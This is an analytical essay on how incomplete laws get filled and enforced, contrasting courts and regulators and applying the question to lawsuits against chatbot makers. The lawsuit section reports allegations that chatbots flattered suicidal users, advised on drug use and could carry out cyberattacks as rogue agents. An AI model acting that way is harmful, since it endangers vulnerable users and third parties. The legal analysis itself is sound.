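# Regulators or courts: who should enforce incomplete rules for frontier technology

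## What an incomplete rule is and who can complete it

In law and economics, a law is incomplete if it does not unambiguously state every harmful act its makers want it to cover. The concept comes with the claim that all laws are incomplete to some degree. Someone must later decide what an incomplete law covers, and someone must enforce it. Legislatures, courts and regulatory agencies can each do part of this work, at different times and with different powers. Who does what matters most where an activity changes faster than legislation, as financial markets did in the nineteenth century and as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) does now.

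### Electricity and the law of theft

Electricity provided an early example of an incomplete rule. In the late nineteenth century, some people in Germany connected their homes to the power lines without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking a "thing" (*Sache*) out of someone else's possession, and the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, acquitted them because it held that electricity was not a thing. *Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu 2003) traces the acquittal to the principle *nulla poena sine lege*, no punishment without a law. The court reasoned that extending the theft provision by analogy would amount to making law.

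That left the problem with the legislature. Electricity had come up in the Reichstag in February 1899, and the bill later took less than four weeks to go from first reading on 27 February 1900 to third reading on 23 March, according to the *Elektrizität* entry in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index of the debates. The resulting statute, the *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900), made it a crime to draw off someone else's current through a conductor not meant for the regular supply, with intent to appropriate it unlawfully.

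American courts reached the same result without waiting for a new statute. In 1937 the Supreme Court of Illinois reinstated an indictment for the larceny of 70,601 kilowatt-hours. It borrowed its test from the Philippine Supreme Court's *United States v. Ignacio Carlos* (1911), a case about a customer who had run a "jumper" wire around his meter. Under that test, a thing could be stolen if it was "capable of appropriation by another than the owner", even if it had no physical form. Defendants in New York were still contesting the question in 1978. Judge Aaron F. Goldstein refused to dismiss charges of tampering with Consolidated Edison's meters, and reported that he could find no decision against treating electricity as something a person can steal, although there was one in Germany.

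Wording explains part of the difference. New York's larceny statute covered "any article, substance or thing of value", which is broader than *Sache*. But an East German court later read the same German word the other way, so wording does not explain all of it. The defendant had tapped the supply for two years, at a cost of 1,562.64 marks, and argued that energy was not a *Sache*. According to the law journal Neue Justiz (1971), the court replied that the code protected socialist property as a whole, whatever its material form. The two courts disagreed about how far a judge may extend a criminal statute.

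In England, Parliament made the fraudulent taking of electricity punishable in an electric lighting act of 1882 and kept a separate offence in section 13 of the *Theft Act 1968*. Pistor and Xu instead group the English courts with the American ones and credit them with developing a principle of "abstracting electricity". But in 1975 an English court held that electricity was not property that could be stolen under the 1968 act. New South Wales also created its offence by statute, in the *Crimes (Further Amendment) Act, 1929*. So whether courts or legislatures filled the gap does not divide neatly between common-law countries, where judges openly make law, and civil-law countries, where in theory they only interpret it.

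### Two ways for a law to be incomplete

Pistor and Xu define a complete law as one that stipulates all its relevant applications unambiguously, so that a court can enforce it literally once it has the evidence. Every other law is incomplete. Whether the law covers an act is a separate question from whether anyone can prove the act, and it comes first. A court could know exactly who ran which wire to which house and still not know whether running the wire was theft.

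The German theft provision was what Pistor and Xu call Type II incomplete law, because it specified the acts to prevent but missed others that did similar harm. Criminal codes are mostly built this way. Separate provisions for theft, embezzlement and damage to property all protect ownership, but none covers every way to violate it. Pistor and Xu conjecture that legislatures accept the gaps for the sake of *nulla poena sine lege* (no punishment without law). This principle gives people fair warning of what the state will punish, but it lets some go free after doing what nearly everyone regards as wrong.

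Type I incomplete law, by contrast, names a broad outcome to avoid and leaves open which acts count. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, is the standard case. The German Civil Code obliges anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property "or any other right" to pay for the damage, without listing any acts that might cause the injury. Such a provision can cover a technology that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed the law, but people cannot know from it in advance exactly which acts are covered.

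Pistor and Xu acknowledge that their distinction draws on a similar one in older legal writing, between rules and standards. In practice, many statutes mix the two. For example, Pistor and Xu read New York's offence of theft of services as a move from Type II to Type I, but Goldstein's description of it mentions restaurants, hotels, railways, subways and buses, which sounds at least as much like a longer list as an open-ended outcome.

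### Why more detail does not complete a law

Some laws are incomplete because they are badly drafted, and others are incomplete by design. A legislature that trusts its courts may write broadly and let them fill the gaps, while one that does not may try to specify everything. Pistor and Xu make the stronger claim that even a careful legislature trying to write a complete law would fail, because a law has to last and to apply to many people in circumstances more varied than any drafter can imagine. Technological change then breaks provisions that used to work. Theft, for example, was a well-defined and fairly complete concept until it became possible to take something valuable that was not a physical object.

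A legislature could write a more complete law by making it less general. In the nineteenth century, American states chartered many companies by individual bills, and a law written for one company can settle far more of that company's affairs than a law written for all of them. But every new case and every later change needed another bill, the bills gave no guidance to anyone else, and they attracted lobbying and allegations of corruption. Delaware passed a general incorporation act in 1883, but companies kept asking for special treatment, and in 1897 the state amended its constitution to forbid special charters.

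The other obvious remedy is to keep the law general and write more into it, but the additions tend to be incomplete too, as Germany's electricity statute shows. The act of 1900 closed the gap that the Reichsgericht had found, but it described only one method of taking electricity, through an irregular conductor. Eight years later the Reichstag adopted a resolution asking for an amendment that would protect electrical energy "more effectively than hitherto", according to the index kept by the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek. The offence moved into the Criminal Code in 1953, as section 248c. Lawyers were still arguing about what it covered in 2009, when an employer dismissed a worker for charging a mobile phone at the office with about 0.00014 euros' worth of electricity.

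Brodowski (2010), in *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?*, sets out competing answers to whether a wall socket is a conductor meant for regular supply if the employer has not allowed the particular device. On one widespread view, criminal liability can depend on whether an appliance was already plugged in when the employee found it or whether the employee plugged it in. Brodowski thinks this distinction is artificial and would treat the socket as open to any device if the employer provides it for general use. He still thinks the offence has a use, and the 882 cases in 2007 support that view. The detail that the legislature added dealt with the problem it knew about but not with the next one.

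Austria's code also had a specific offence of taking energy, and in 1985 prosecutors tried to apply it to watching cable television without paying. The country's supreme court held in OGH's *12 Os 156/85* (1985) that a cable network neither converts nor delivers energy, so the offence did not apply. The neighbouring offence of obtaining services by deception did not apply either. New York's legislature has meanwhile kept adding to its list of what counts as property. By 2018 the definition in the New York Penal Law's *Larceny; Definitions of Terms* (2018) included electricity, gas, steam and water, as well as computer data and computer programs.

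### Where the theory comes from

Pistor, then at Columbia Law School, and Xu, then at the London School of Economics, presented a first version of the article at Harvard in April 2001. They circulated working papers in 2002 and published the article in 2003 in New York University's *Journal of International Law and Politics*.

Pistor and Xu started from a theory of contracts that the economist Oliver Hart and others had developed from the 1980s on. A contract is complete if it specifies, for every relevant contingency, who has to do what and who gets what. No real contract does this, so someone has to decide the cases it doesn't cover. The economists answered that the owner of the asset decides, because owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it, that is, every right of control that no contract has assigned to someone else. Pistor and Xu ask the same question about law, where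 nobody is the owner and the answer is less obvious. They also think the problem is worse in law. A law addresses more people than a contract does and usually lasts longer, and the parties cannot simply renegotiate it afterwards, since the rule of law restricts retroactive changes, especially in criminal matters.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, writing outside the contract literature, explained why lawmakers cannot foresee every case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a world with a finite number of features, where people knew every feature and every way the features could combine. A legislature in such a world could provide for everything in advance, but "plainly this world is not our world." Hart also described the usual solution, in which the legislature sets very general standards and an administrative body that knows the field makes the specific rules. Pistor and Xu acknowledge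 that they add little to this description. They instead turn one passage of a general theory of law into a question of institutional design, centred on enforcement.

James Landis, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, had argued for that emphasis from experience. He wrote in a 1938 book that industry needed "uninterrupted supervisory interest", which a judge could not supply. Litigation, he argued, left too much to the initiative of private parties, some of them far weaker than their opponents, and this created a demand for an official with the power to start a case.

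### Legislatures, courts and regulators

Residual lawmaking power is Pistor and Xu's term for the power to interpret an existing law, adapt it to changed circumstances and extend it to new cases. Somebody always holds this power. The Reichsgericht returned it to the Reichstag by declining to use it, while the Illinois court kept it. Even judges who insist that they only interpret use a little of it whenever the answer does not follow directly from the words of the law.

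Someone must also have the power to enforce the rule. The theory's main distinction is between reactive enforcement, which starts only when someone else brings a case, and proactive enforcement, which the enforcer can start itself. A proactive enforcer can control entry to an activity, monitor it, investigate, order someone to stop, and impose penalties or ask a court to impose them.

| | When it makes law | What prompts it | Can it start enforcement? |
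|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Before harm (*ex ante*), by statute; a full revision typically takes years | Information that it gathers for itself | No; it leaves enforcement to others |
| Court | Mostly after harm (*ex post*), case by case | A case that someone else brings | No; it is a reactive enforcer |
| Regulator | Before and after harm, by adjusting its rules continuously | Its own monitoring and investigations | Yes; it is a proactive enforcer |

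Courts have to wait for cases to come to them, however good their judges are, because a judge who went looking for defendants would no longer be a neutral arbiter between them and their accusers. Courts can grant an injunction before harm occurs, but only if somebody asks for one. They also see a skewed sample of what is going on, since many disputes never reach a courtroom and even more never reach an appeal. A strong judiciary does not seem to relieve the legislature of much work either. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, company law statutes changed more often in England and Delaware than in France and Germany.

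Pistor and Xu illustrate proactive enforcement with a police officer who stops a car. The driver need not have broken any rule. Driving that looks wrong, or even suspiciously exact compliance with the rules, can be enough. The officer can give the driver an alcohol test, keep the car off the road if the test is positive, and issue a fine, all before anyone is hurt. Only a court can convict the driver. The police can enforce the legal alcohol limit, but they cannot change it when drivers find some new way to be dangerous. In Pistor and Xu's theory, a standing regulator can both keep making rules, within limits set by the legislature, and enforce them on its own initiative. The regulator need not be part of the state, so a stock exchange that sets listing conditions and checks that companies meet them also qualifies.

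This makes regulators sound better than they may be. In the companion working paper, *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (2002), Pistor and Xu warn that proactive enforcement is expensive and can stop beneficial activities. The comparison also rests on the large assumption that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to serve the public good. Pistor and Xu set aside corruption, poor incentives and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. They call these matters important but secondary, because abolishing a captured agency would bring back the under-enforcement that led to its creation. That is a fair reason to keep the two problems apart, but it is not evidence that an actual agency will do better than an actual court. The theory in this form compares the institutions only by their timing and their power to act first.

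No arrangement of these powers completes the law, and Pistor and Xu describe all of them as second best. A legislature facing a particular technology still has to choose one. It can forbid specific acts or forbid an outcome. It can keep the power to extend the law, leave it to judges or delegate it to an agency, and it can decide whether anyone may intervene before a victim sues. There would be little reason to pay for an agency if the threat of lawsuits made developers careful enough.

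## Would courts alone deter harm when the rule is unclear?

A court that acts only after harm has occurred can still prevent harm if people expect to be penalized for causing it. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. Someone considering a harmful act compares the gain with the expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If the expected sanction is at least as large as the gain, the person can expect no net benefit from the act.

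Pistor and Xu point out that the literature following Becker implicitly assumes a complete law, because it treats the chance of a sanction as the chance of getting caught. Under an incomplete law, a court may also acquit because the law does not cover the act, as the Reichsgericht did, so the chance of a sanction has two parts. Let p be the probability that someone finds the evidence and brings a case. Let q be the probability that the court, once it has the case, holds that the law covers the act. If S is the sanction and b is the gain, the law deters the act when

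p × q × S ≥ b

Becker's condition is the special case in which q equals 1.

Suppose a firm would gain 40 units of money from an unsafe shortcut and would pay 400 if it lost in court, and half of all such shortcuts lead to a case. These figures are invented.

| p | q | Sanction | Expected sanction | Does it deter a gain of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 400 | 180 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 400 | 20 | No |
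| 1.0 | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | Only just |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 400 | 8 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 800 | 40 | Only just |

The firm is strongly deterred from the shortcut when the law clearly covers it, but takes it when coverage is doubtful, even though the sanction is the same. Its choice changes at a q of 0.2. In the third row, the expected sanction only just matches the gain even if every shortcut ends up in court, so better detection is a poor substitute for a clear law. Pistor and Xu make this point when they argue that an incomplete law can be under-enforced even when enforcers have plenty of resources.

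The fourth row allows for the effect of q on p. Lawsuits cost money, so victims who doubt that the law covers their injury may not sue. They are even less likely to ask for an injunction before the injury happens. An unclear law therefore weakens deterrence both in the cases that reach court and by reducing the number that do.

### Why not just raise the sanction?

Doubling the sanction, the remedy implied by the last row of the table, works only if the firm can pay. The lower q is, the larger the sanction has to be, and at a q of 0.01 the firm in the example would have to face a sanction of 8,000. If its assets are worth 500, the firm is judgment-proof above that amount, so a larger judgment deters it no more than a judgment of 500 would, and the expected sanction at a q of 0.1 cannot exceed 25.

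Legislatures can respond by requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before they take up a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve both people's decisions about whether to engage in the activity and the care they take. The requirements can also exclude people with few assets whose activity would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. If it can't, insurance reduces care because the customer no longer bears the loss. Both requirements raise the sanction a firm can pay, but they don't clarify what the law covers.

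The ban on retroactive criminal punishment prevents legislators from waiting until somebody causes harm, amending the law, and then punishing that person under the amendment. The Reichstag's statute of 1900 therefore could not be used to punish the people the Reichsgericht had already acquitted. An amendment raises q only for later acts. Civil courts are less restricted, because a judge who extends tort law to a new kind of injury normally applies the extension to the defendant in the case.

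Higher sanctions also deter firms whose products are harmless. Suppose a second firm has a new, harmless product that would earn it 30, and there is a 0.1 chance that a court would mistakenly apply the same vague law to it. With a sanction of 400 and the same p of 0.5, the expected sanction is 20 and the firm sells the product. With a sanction of 800, the expected sanction is 40 and the firm does not. Pistor and Xu stress that many new activities in a changing field are productive and only some are harmful. If the law does not distinguish between them in advance, a larger sanction discourages both.

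### What case law can repair

In their companion paper, Pistor and Xu define deterrence failure as the social welfare lost when an enforcement regime cannot deter harmful actions. They model the choice between courts and a regime with a regulator, and conclude that courts may suffer from deterrence failure when the law is incomplete. Their explanation in *Incomplete Law* depends on how much residual lawmaking power the courts hold.

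If courts have no power to extend the law, they must dismiss every case that the law does not unambiguously cover. For a new kind of harmful act, q is then zero until the legislature amends the law, and no sanction, however large, can deter the act before then. If courts have some power to extend the law, q is above zero from the start. People who look for gaps risk having a judge close the gap at their expense, so they are likely to be more cautious. Pistor and Xu accept that such courts deter more than courts that only apply the letter of the law.

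Court rulings also make the law clearer for later cases. Once an appeal court has held that the shortcut in the example is unlawful, q for the next firm might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the expected sanction from 20 to 180. Deterrence then fails only before the ruling, which is tolerable if the next harmful act resembles the last one. In a fast-moving field it often won't, and each new practice starts again with a low q. How much this matters depends on the harm done before a court rules. When company directors breach their duties to shareholders, the loss usually stays within one company and the shareholders have a fair chance of recovering some of it. Pistor and Xu are content to leave such cases to courts, but not cases where the harm spreads to large numbers of people, because a good precedent doesn't help those who have already been hurt.

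The argument shows that deterrence can fail, but not how often, because nobody in this debate has measured q for a real technology. A related paper, *Enforcement Failure under Incomplete Law* (2009), also says only that deterrence "may" fail, and adds that regulators can fail as well under certain conditions.

### Reasons for deterrence to fail under a clear law

Courts can deter too little harm even when everyone knows what the law covers. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied this problem two decades before Pistor and Xu. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he identified four factors that determine whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or safety rules.

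A company usually knows more than an official about how dangerous its activity is and what it would cost to make it safer. Liability uses that knowledge by making the company pay for harm and letting it choose its precautions. An official who knows less may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth, or miss the ones that matter. But an official can know more than the company when the relevant facts come from research that no single company has reason to pay for.

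Liability can deter too little when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a precaution costing 30 would remove a 5 percent chance of a harm of 1,000. The precaution is worth 50 to society, so the company ought to take it. But a company with assets of 200 can lose only 200, so the precaution is worth 10 to the company, and it will not spend the 30. A rule that requires the precaution in advance applies whether or not the company could pay for the harm.

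**Injurers may escape suit.** Victims may not know who hurt them, the harm may appear years later, or each victim may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Each of these problems makes a suit less likely and so lowers p.

Liability incurs administrative costs, such as lawyers' and judges' time, mainly when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful firms as well as careless ones. Pistor and Xu reply that society pays for courts even when little goes wrong. They concede, however, that judges can turn to other disputes, whereas a specialised regulator cannot.

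Knowledge and administrative costs usually favour liability, while the chance that those who cause harm cannot pay for it or will escape suit favours regulation. Shavell concluded that societies' actual choices between the two were broadly rational. Many activities have some features that favour liability and others that favour regulation, which is one reason to use them together.

Inability to pay caps S, and escape from suit lowers p. None of the four determinants concerns q. Pistor and Xu's addition is therefore narrower than it may look, but it affects the choice of remedy. Compulsory insurance helps when S is capped, and rules that make it easier to sue help when p is low. If q is the problem, someone has to settle what the law covers, preferably before the harm occurs. Pistor and Xu also think Shavell defined the regulator too narrowly, as an authority that sets a level of care once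 and in advance. A regulator that keeps adjusting its rules should have a smaller knowledge disadvantage, though probably still some.

### When an unclear rule makes people too careful

An unclear law can deter too much, not just too little as in the arguments so far. John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed this in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics. They dropped the assumption that people either commit an act or refrain from it. In their model, the defendant chooses how much risk to run, as a railway does when it decides how much to spend on stopping sparks from its engines.

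A defendant chooses a level of risk, x. More risk brings the defendant a benefit B(x), for instance by saving on precautions, and imposes an expected harm L(x) on others. The best level for society, x*, is the one at which a little more risk would benefit the defendant exactly as much as it would harm others. The law sets a maximum permitted level, and a defendant who exceeds it pays for all the harm. A defendant who knows that the maximum is x* will choose x*, since going lower gains nothing and going higher triggers liability.

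Now suppose that the law says only "reasonable care", and that the defendant learns where the court draws the line after choosing x. Let F(x) be the probability that a defendant who chooses x is liable. The expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x), and at x* the effect of taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with x. If the whole expression is positive, the defendant takes too much risk, and if it is negative, too little. The part before the minus sign is the familiar reason for under-deterrence, since the defendant might escape liability and so does not bear the full cost of extra risk. The part after it pushes the other way. Less risk lowers the bill, but it also lowers the chance of receiving a bill at all.

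An invented example shows how strong this second effect can be. An accident would cost 1,000, and the best level of risk for society is 10 percent a year. At that level, reducing the risk by one percentage point costs the firm about 10, which is also what it saves everyone else. The court will hold the firm liable if its risk is above a limit, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15 percent. At 10 percent risk, the expected harm is 100 and the firm has an even chance of being held liable, so its expected liability is 50. At 9 percent, the expected harm falls to 90 and the chance of liability to 0.4, so its expected liability is 36. The firm can save 14 by spending about 10, so it will take more care than is best for society. The court in this example is as likely to be too lenient as too strict, so the excess caution does not come from bias in the court.

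The result depends on how courts calculate damages. Some courts make a careless defendant pay only for the harm beyond what a careful defendant would have caused. A firm that slightly violates the standard then pays almost nothing, so it gains little by staying well within it. In the example, a firm that moved from 10 to 11 percent would add 5.5 to its expected payments and save about 10 on precautions. Calfee and Craswell prove that under this damages rule, uncertainty never leads to too much care and generally leads to too little.

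It also undermines Bentham's popular advice that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be", which economists turned into a formula that multiplies the damages by one over the probability of punishment. In the example, the firm would have an even chance of liability at the best level of risk, so the formula would double the damages. But the firm is already too careful, and the right multiplier is about 0.7. Calfee and Craswell find that the formula works if the court charges only for the additional harm, or if the defendant has just two options, such as committing a murder or not. Even with two options, as the economist I. P. L. P'ng had pointed out, courts sometimes punish people who refrained, and deterrence then depends on how much more likely punishment is for those who commit the act than for those who refrain.

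*Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1984) discusses the model's legal applications for lawyers. A legislature could offset the distortion by adjusting damages, or by deliberately setting the official standard above or below the best level of care. Both remedies are hard to apply because the legislature would need to know how uncertain defendants are. Calfee and Craswell also admit that very little is known about how changing a standard's wording affects what courts do.

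### Which result applies

The two arguments concern different kinds of doubt. In Calfee and Craswell's model, people are unsure how much care an applicable law demands, and this can lead to excess caution because taking more care lowers their chance of liability. In the electricity cases, the doubt was whether the law applied at all. A household that tapped the line for one lamp instead of ten took less current, but that did not affect whether electricity counted as a "thing". When people doubt whether the law covers a kind of act or injury, they have nothing to gain from moderation, and deterrence weakens in the way Pistor and Xu describe.

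Many defendants face both kinds of uncertainty at once, and the two models can be combined. The firm that could save 14 by spending 10 would expect to save only 1.4 if there were a 0.1 chance that the law covered its activity at all, so it would not spend the money. Excess caution in this example requires the chance that the law applies, multiplied by the chance that an accident leads to a lawsuit, to be above roughly 0.7. If only half of all accidents lead to a lawsuit, the firm takes too little care even when the law certainly applies. A narrower range of possible standards would make caution more attractive, because each step would reduce the chance of liability by more, although the firm would also be safe from liability sooner and stop there. Uncertainty about the standard of care is therefore most likely to produce excess caution in established areas of law where victims usually sue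 and usually have a valid kind of claim. This may be true of medical malpractice, but it is less likely for a technology that has not yet produced a body of case law.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm however careful it was, which removes doubt about how much care a court will require. The defendant bears the full cost of whatever level of risk it chooses. Doubt remains about which harms count and who caused them. How far AI developers face either kind of doubt depends on the details of tort doctrine.

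Calfee and Craswell assume that the defendant cares only about average outcomes, but they show that a defendant who dislikes risk will lean further towards caution when courts award full damages. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, consider a firm facing an enforcer who goes after the worst violations. Such a firm gains nothing from turning out to be far more compliant than necessary, but loses a lot from turning out to be far less compliant. More uncertainty clearly reduces its profits, but may change its behaviour only slightly, in either direction. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. If this explanation is right, an industry's complaint that the law is vague is good evidence that vagueness costs it money, but weak evidence that vagueness has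 made it either safer or more timid.

### When it pays to write the rule in advance

A legislature might try to remove as much doubt about the law as it can. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this as a question of cost. In Kaplow's terms, a rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court applies it. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to investigate the activity and decide what to require. Standards tend to cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court would say, and the court has to work it out afresh in each case.

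It is then crucial how often the same situation recurs. Suppose a good rule costs 1,000 to write, and each decision governed by the law costs 6 in legal advice and court time under a standard but only 1 under the rule. The rule pays for itself after 200 decisions. Traffic law governs more decisions than that every morning. A rule for an activity that only a few companies carry out, each in its own way, might never reach 200, and a rule that technology makes obsolete after 50 decisions would lose money.

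These sums leave out the law's effect on behaviour, which Kaplow also counts. If people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it. Under a standard, some people will guess wrong and others will not pay for legal advice. For an activity that could do very great harm, avoiding a single bad guess might justify the cost of a rule that governs only a few decisions. That is a plausible argument for specifying some duties of frontier AI developers in advance, even though there are few of them. But it works only if the rule-writers know which precautions reduce the danger, because a precise rule that requires the wrong precaution would lead developers to take it reliably.

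Kaplow also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A legislature can write a rule with many distinctions, and a court can apply a standard by looking at one or two facts. People often confuse timing with detail when they complain that rules are crude and praise standards for taking account of circumstances. A rule such as the 1900 electricity statute is crude because its makers put in little detail. Adding detail also costs money, both for those who write the law and for those who have to read it, so at some point a further distinction is not worth making.

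Courts can turn a standard into something like a rule through precedent, and later defendants benefit from the work the court did in the first case. But even if an activity looks dangerous, a court cannot decide to do that work early.

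## Can liability suits reach the harms of frontier AI?

American courts have started that work for chatbots, because bereaved families sued. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over their son's suicide. By May 2026 people had brought more than two dozen suits against chatbot makers over suicides, breakdowns, stalking and mass shootings, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). In February 2026 a San Francisco court took on twelve of the cases against OpenAI as a coordinated group, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).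 By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Most of these cases concern one user and one conversation, not the large-scale harms that people fear from frontier AI. But tort law is not limited to particular technologies, so a family suing over a conversation faces many of the same legal questions as a hospital suing over a cyberattack.

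### Is a chatbot a product?

A plaintiff can sue for negligence, which requires showing that the developer was careless, or for strict product liability, which requires showing that the product was defective, however careful its maker was. Strict liability is usually easier to prove, but it applies only if the defendant sold a product. Courts must therefore decide whether "product" covers AI, much as they had to decide whether *Sache* covered electricity. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically viewed software as a service rather than a product, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

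The fullest ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a May 2025 order in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go forward. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, who teaches technology law at Santa Clara University, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can describe the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He would limit product liability to physical goods.

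The objection has some force for a chatbot that flatters a suicidal user. A plaintiff can describe the flattery as a design flaw or as something the chatbot expressed, and that choice may decide the case. The objection has less force for an AI agent that breaks into someone's computer, since the victim complains about what the agent did and not about any idea it conveyed. A model that explains how to make a weapon is harder to classify, because the danger lies in the information itself.

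### From duty to damages

A plaintiff suing for negligence first has to show that the developer owed a duty of care. According to the blog AI Laws, the judge in Garcia's case asked whether the defendants had created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and found that they had by releasing the app to the public. That test is generous to users who sue, but it is less clear what a developer owes to strangers whom a user attacks. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

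It is also unclear who in the supply chain owes the duty. Garcia sued Google as a component maker, alleging that it had built the original model, helped integrate it into the app and supplied cloud computing. The judge let the product liability claim against Google proceed. Goldman worries that any company that licenses its models could then be strictly liable for what others build with them, and that companies would respond by declining to license them.

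Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done. The families claim that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT at issue in most of their cases, after too little safety testing. No court has decided how much testing is enough. Calfee and Craswell modelled this kind of uncertainty, which can lead a developer to take too much care or too little. Courts usually look for a specific precaution that the defendant knew of, or should have known of, and failed to take. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer that follows the best current practice may not be in breach, even if it would have been wiser not to release the model.

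Foreseeability affects both whether a defendant owes a duty and how far its liability extends. Garcia pointed out that in 2021, before Google engineers left to found Character.AI, Google employees had raised concerns that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The judge accepted that these concerns could support an inference that Google knew about the defect. This gives developers an incentive not to study the dangers of their models, because written findings become evidence for a future plaintiff and a developer that never looked can at least argue that it did not know. A court may answer that it should have looked, but that is harder to prove. The more a harm differs from anything seen before, the easier it is for a defendant to call it unforeseeable.

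The plaintiff also has to prove causation. Under tort law, a defendant can be liable if its conduct was one substantial cause among several. OpenAI denies that its technology caused Adam Raine's death, and Goldman told the New York Times that tracing psychological harm to a single cause is impossible in most cases. Chat logs give these plaintiffs an unusually detailed record. Leila Turner-Scott at first blamed drugs for the death of her son, Sam Nelson, and only later found the advice that ChatGPT had given him about taking them. Victims of an attack planned on a freely downloadable model may never find such a record, because criminals can run the model on their own computers.

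A developer may avoid liability if the harm resulted from another person's crime. Traditionally, a deliberate crime relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability unless that kind of crime was foreseeable. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The issue matters beyond this shooting because many of the worst scenarios for frontier AI involve a malicious user. Several US senators from both parties want Congress to make developers and users liable for misuse, including cyberattacks by rogue agents, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. Their proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly impose this liability.

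Finally, tort law compensates people for injuries that have already happened. If a developer releases a dangerous model but it happens to injure no one, nobody has a claim. American courts also generally refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. If an AI agent disabled a payment network, the network's owner might recover the cost of repairs, but thousands of shops would probably get nothing for their lost sales.

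Defendants also raise free speech as a separate defence. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that forcing ChatGPT not to discuss self-harm would violate the First Amendment. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". Goldman thinks that was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting replies that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

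A plaintiff who is likely to win on each disputed legal question may still be unlikely to win on all of them. Suppose that a plaintiff has to win on five questions and has a 0.7 chance on each, given success on the ones before. Then q, the probability that the court applies the law to the act, is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. In the example of the unsafe shortcut, the firm stopped being careful when q fell below 0.2. Plaintiffs improve their odds by pleading several theories, so that a negligence claim survives if the court decides that a chatbot is not a product. But some defences, such as free speech, could defeat several theories together.

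### What the courts have settled

In the Garcia order, the judge ruled only on motions to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The defendants could have contested duty, causation and speech again once there was evidence, and then on appeal. Instead, in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

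Pistor and Xu's account of how courts fill gaps in an incomplete law depends on rulings that later defendants can read. A settlement may compensate a family, but it produces no ruling, and if the sum is secret, other developers cannot tell what similar conduct would cost them. A company facing dozens of similar suits also has a reason to settle those it is most likely to lose and fight those it is most likely to win, so the resulting precedents may favour defendants.

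The cases against OpenAI had not filled the gap by December 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question in the San Francisco proceeding. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg had refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. But the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg decided only that the suit overlapped too little with the state cases to justify waiting for them. Meanwhile, the technology had changed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026, the month in which the San Francisco court coordinated the first twelve cases.

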